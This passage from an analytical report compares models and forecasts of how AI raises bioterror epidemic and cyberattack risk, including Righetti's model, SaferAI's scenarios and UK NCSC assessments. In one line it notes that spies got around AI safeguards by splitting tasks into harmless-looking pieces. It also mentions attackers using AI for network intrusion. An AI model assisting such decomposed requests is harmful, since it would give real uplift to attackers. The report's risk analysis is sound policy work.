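PhDs' higher attempt rate makes AI's effect look smaller, because most of the starting risk then comes from the group with the smallest relative uplift. If PhDs started with the same attempt rate as STEM graduates, total risk would be lower in both scenarios, but AI would raise it about nineteenfold.

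### Inputs that are easy to misread

The second test, on attack planning, changes none of the numbers in the model. The novices' 26% operational success rate applies to people capable enough to make a virus without AI. With AI, less capable people can also make one, which should lower the average success rate. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels this fall, and leaves the rate at 26%.

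That rate is uncertain, and four of Righetti's results tables mislabel success rates as the share who would be caught or stopped. One also gives 33% for novices instead of 26%. Taken literally, the labels imply more than 200,000 able people without AI. Treating 65% and 26% as success rates gives 97,500, much closer to the published 89,000.

The choice of rate affects each group's share of attacks. In the survey that supplied some of Righetti's evidence, the median expert thought that only about 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the necessary materials, even without mandatory screening of orders. At that rate, the yearly epidemic risk with AI would be about 0.6%, and PhDs would be behind 40% of attacks. At the 50% rate from Righetti's discussion, the risk would be about 2%, and PhDs would be behind 12% of attacks.

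The published death figures are medians, which understate expected harm because expected harm is an average. Multiplying the point estimates gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it, twice the published medians. The gap arises because Righetti's estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is an average, pulled up by rare, enormous epidemics, and a typical simulated epidemic kills fewer people. If the simulated results follow a log-normal curve, their average is about four times their median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it, the same sevenfold rise as in the medians.

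### If experts' attacks are deadlier

Righetti uses the same death toll and the same 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, whatever the attacker's training. Some reviewers objected, and one expected a molecular biology PhD to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as a STEM graduate, partly because a biologist would make better choices.

If the true factor were 100, PhDs would account for 96% of expected deaths even with AI, and total expected deaths would roughly double instead of rising sevenfold. Nearly all of that increase would come from the assumption that AI raises PhDs' laboratory success from 20% to 40%, for which Righetti had no trial data. If AI didn't help PhDs, expected deaths would rise by only 7%, even though a million more people could attack.

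If PhDs' attacks were about seven times as deadly as everyone else's, the two groups would contribute equally to the added deaths. The case for concentrating on novices therefore depends on how deadly attacks are at each skill level. Righetti's model does not vary deadliness by skill, and trials of novices cannot measure it.

### A higher ceiling with no more attackers

In the third test, Righetti raises the ceiling of harm by increasing the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. Median expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, although the number of people able to attack and how often they try stay the same. On these figures, widening the pool of attackers adds 12,000 deaths a year, and raising the ceiling then adds 38,000.

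The order matters, because the deadlier virus multiplies the harm from everyone who can already make one. With only the original 97,500 able people, the same change in severity would add far fewer deaths. Righetti also assumes that every attacker can use the new design. That assumption fits if a chatbot gives the design to anyone who asks. It fits less well if the design stays with the experts who found it or takes unusual skill to make, because the change would then mostly make attacks by PhDs deadlier.

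The six biosecurity specialists who reviewed the model put even more weight on the ceiling.

| | Righetti | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Able people: no AI, first two tests | 89,000, 981,000 | 75,000, 350,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic: no AI, two tests, three tests | 0.15%, 1.05%, 1.3% | 0.2%, 0.6%, 0.8% |
| Expected deaths a year: no AI, two tests, three tests | 2,000, 14,000, 52,000 | 5,000, 7,000, 68,000 |

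By the specialists' median forecasts, the first two tests add only 2,000 deaths a year and the third adds 61,000. These differences are rough because each median comes from a separate set of answers, and the specialists' forecasts for the two-test scenario ranged from 500 to 550,000 deaths. Still, the specialists expected a smaller increase in the number of capable people than Righetti did, and a larger effect from a worse virus.

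With the five superforecasters included, the reviewers' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year (0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) when AI passed the first two tests, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. One reviewer declined to raise the attempt rates because that seemed too speculative. Another did not believe AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all. A third expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people do.

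The reviewers also disagreed about how expertise relates to willingness to attack. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, for instance because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. This assumption about willingness determines whether PhDs or novices carry out most attacks before AI.

### Nine cyber scenarios from amateurs to states

Cyberattacks come from a much wider range of groups, and there is no agreed estimate of how many attackers are in any of them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the risk-modelling method of SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, to nine scenarios, each with one kind of attacker, target and attack. They grade the attackers on RAND's scale, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5).

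| Tier | Attack | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud | Rises, by more than in any other scenario |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Rises |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rises |
| OC3 | Flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Falls |
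| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage | Falls |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They did this first for a world with little or no useful AI, then for two levels of AI ability. The lower level was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best models solved 55% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and 12.5% in another. At the higher level, AI could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. The agents of late 2026, which have taken over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, are probably closer to the higher level.

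They split the change in harm into three kinds of uplift:

- Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it.
- Volume uplift is the number of attacks launched in a year with AI, divided by the number without it. If twice as many people attack and each makes 50% more attempts, volume uplift is 3.
- Target uplift is the extent to which attackers can move on to larger or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so they looked for it by comparing small and large targets.

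Efficacy uplift is a relative uplift, as the term is used for trials. Volume uplift covers how many people attack and how often, which trials leave out. Expected harm changes by the product of these two uplifts and the factor by which damage per success changes. With an efficacy uplift of 1.5, a volume uplift of 3 and no change in damage per success, expected harm would be 4.5 times as high.

The results show no clear trend by attackers' skill level. Amateur phishing gained most overall, and amateur phishing and data theft had the largest uplifts in volume. Data theft and espionage were the only scenarios in which the AI of 2025 did not raise the chance of success. No single one of the four factors drove the results in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The reasons given for this were a greater risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure.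 In the misuse cases of 2026, by contrast, the clearest change was that small groups handled more victims.

Evidence of target uplift was mixed. More ransomware attackers targeted small firms, but the number targeting large firms changed little. With the stronger AI, the number of attackers targeting large infrastructure sites grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large sites grew more slowly.

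### Simulated experts and two puzzling falls

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of these values. Nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the model answer as five different experts, and one human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The specialists estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times the model's. If the model's estimates were similarly low in the other scenarios, the published increases are too small. The specialists also disagreed with each other most about the quantities, which determine how many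 attackers there are at each skill level.

Comparisons between tiers are even weaker, because the bias may differ by tier. A simulated expert might have a lot of information about phishing, which companies and police describe at length, but little about how states run their most secret operations.

The fall in expected harm for espionage looks like a case of this. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would slow elite spies down or mislead them. They also conceded that such spies would be skilled enough to limit the problem. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which lies in how the estimates turn into averages. For quantities, they use a curve whose average is:

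(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage without AI is 1 unit, in a range from 0.1 to 15, which gives an average of about 3.2. A simulated expert thinks that AI raises the most likely damage to 1.2, but gives a narrow range, from 0.8 to 2. The average in the model then falls by 60%, to about 1.3, even though the expert predicted an increase.

The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, so at least part of the fall for espionage and for ransomware against large firms probably comes from the method. Neither result is good evidence that AI made skilled attackers less dangerous. Narrowing the ranges most affects the scenarios with the rarest and largest losses, because their ranges are the widest, and these scenarios tend to involve capable attackers or big targets.

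The simulated experts justified the large rise for phishing by AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about targets. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda had already inferred from the 2023 crime figures that writing emails was probably not what held phishers back. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### Why the nine scenarios do not add up to a total

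Expected harm is a sum over all attackers, but the nine scenarios cover only selected attacks. Murray and colleagues chose attacks that were common and realistic, and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference. Even perfect estimates for all nine would therefore not show the average effect of AI on cybercrime.

Some harm could also be counted twice. The criminals who steal passwords sell them to others, who may use them for ransomware. The model of password theft includes the cost of those later attacks, and two other models cover ransomware directly.

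Murray and colleagues also excluded amateurs who attack critical infrastructure, because amateurs generally can't do it, but this case matters most for widening the pool of attackers. If AI made such attacks possible, the number of attackers would rise from zero, and multiplying a baseline of zero can't capture that increase. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with attacks that nobody yet makes. Each model is also separate, so none of them covers an amateur who uses AI to move up from phishing to ransomware.

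The ratios also can't be used to rank the scenarios by added harm, since a 20% rise in a $50 billion category of losses adds $10 billion, while a tripling of a $1 billion category adds $2 billion.

The estimates also assume that all attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to it. Both assumptions probably make the estimates too high. Adding a realistic factor for access would probably lower the estimated harm from amateurs more than the estimated harm from states. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards hold novices back, while the Chinese spies whom Anthropic caught got around them by splitting their work into harmless-looking pieces.

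### The British government's assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, also separates attackers by capability, but it uses words where SaferAI uses numbers. Its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked two years ahead and divided attackers into three groups:

- highly capable states
- less capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups
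- hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and political activists with limited skill

The NCSC expected the least skilled attackers to gain more than other groups in phishing and other social engineering, though from a low base. It judged that highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations, such as creating new malware. On this view, AI narrows the skill gap in social engineering but widens it in advanced operations, which would help to explain why SaferAI's models show no simple trend across skill tiers.

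The NCSC also expected AI to give attackers little or no help with moving through a victim's network once inside. That judgement is now out of date, because by early 2026 Anthropic had found attackers using Claude for this. Anthropic treated such use as one of the better signs that a user was dangerous.

In May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* extended the forecast. The NCSC thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Models have since taken over whole simulated networks without guidance, and Google has reported what it calls the first fully automated AI cyberattack. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the automated tools Google has seen left obvious traces, so the forecast may still be right about attacks on well-defended targets.

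Neither assessment estimates how many attackers belong to each group, and the wording doesn't show whether "significant uplift" for thousands of opportunistic criminals would add more or less harm than "moderate uplift" for a few states.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Righetti's survey evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological risk. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

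The respondents expected these capabilities to arrive no earlier than 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a post about the results, reports that research with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found models had already reached some of them. If that is right, the higher forecast was closer to applying than the respondents thought. The specialists also believed that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back to near 0.3%.

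A test score was a poor guide to what beginners could do by hand. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in virology or biosecurity. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their forecasts also moved closer together, though they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result.

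When asked to imagine a future trial of the same kind that found a fivefold uplift, the forecasters associated it with only a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. Righetti's inputs give almost the same answer. If the laboratory success rates of both non-PhD groups rose fivefold and nothing else changed, the number of attacks would rise by a factor of 1.95. The increase is well below fivefold because PhDs account for most of the attacks at the start, and a trial of novices does not measure the uplift to them.

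If novices also became twice as willing to try, as Righetti assumes in the AI scenarios, the factor would be about three. So the forecasters' answer is consistent with novices gaining a good deal of ability but little extra motivation. It would also be consistent with much of the risk coming from states or laboratory accidents, which help for novices would hardly change.

### How much the agreement is worth

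The biological forecasts look fairly consistent. AI raises the chance of an epidemic about sevenfold in Righetti's model, sixfold for the reviewers as a whole, threefold for the specialists among them, and fivefold for the median specialist in the survey. In all four estimates, the yearly chance without AI is between 0.1% and 0.3%.

Righetti's forecast and the survey's measure slightly different things. Righetti counts only people acting alone or in very small groups, with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. The survey covers any epidemic caused by people, with a threshold of 100,000 deaths, and Righetti suggests that laboratory accidents explain part of its higher starting figure. The AI capabilities also differ, since Righetti's scenario requires a proven gain in the laboratory, while the survey's includes a test taken by the AI alone.

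The four forecasts also share people and evidence, so together they provide much less evidence than four independent forecasts would. Righetti used answers from the survey as evidence for several inputs, but reports not having known the survey's overall risk figure when making the baseline estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed the model because of their answers to the survey. All the reviewers read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures.

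The similar totals also depend on different inputs. In Righetti's model, the result depends most on how often people at each skill level try to attack. The specialist reviewers expect AI to add few deaths until it makes the virus itself more dangerous. Survey respondents expect a package of safeguards to remove most of the increase. These views suggest different priorities, such as watching for changes in motive, keeping dangerous designs out of circulation, or screening orders.

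The cyber and biological models agree on the direction of change but on little else. Neither SaferAI nor the NCSC found that AI consistently helps attackers at one end of the skill range more than those at the other. SaferAI's totals depend heavily on rare, large losses, which are the most likely to involve skilled attackers, but its simulated experts tended to trim these losses away.

Better trials would narrow the range for laboratory success, and Righetti expects tests of DNA screening to do the same for operational success. The attempt rate is harder to narrow. The survey's answers for STEM graduates ran from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million graduates a year, and Righetti doubts that public research can reduce that range much. Government agencies with private records of foiled plots may have a better chance.
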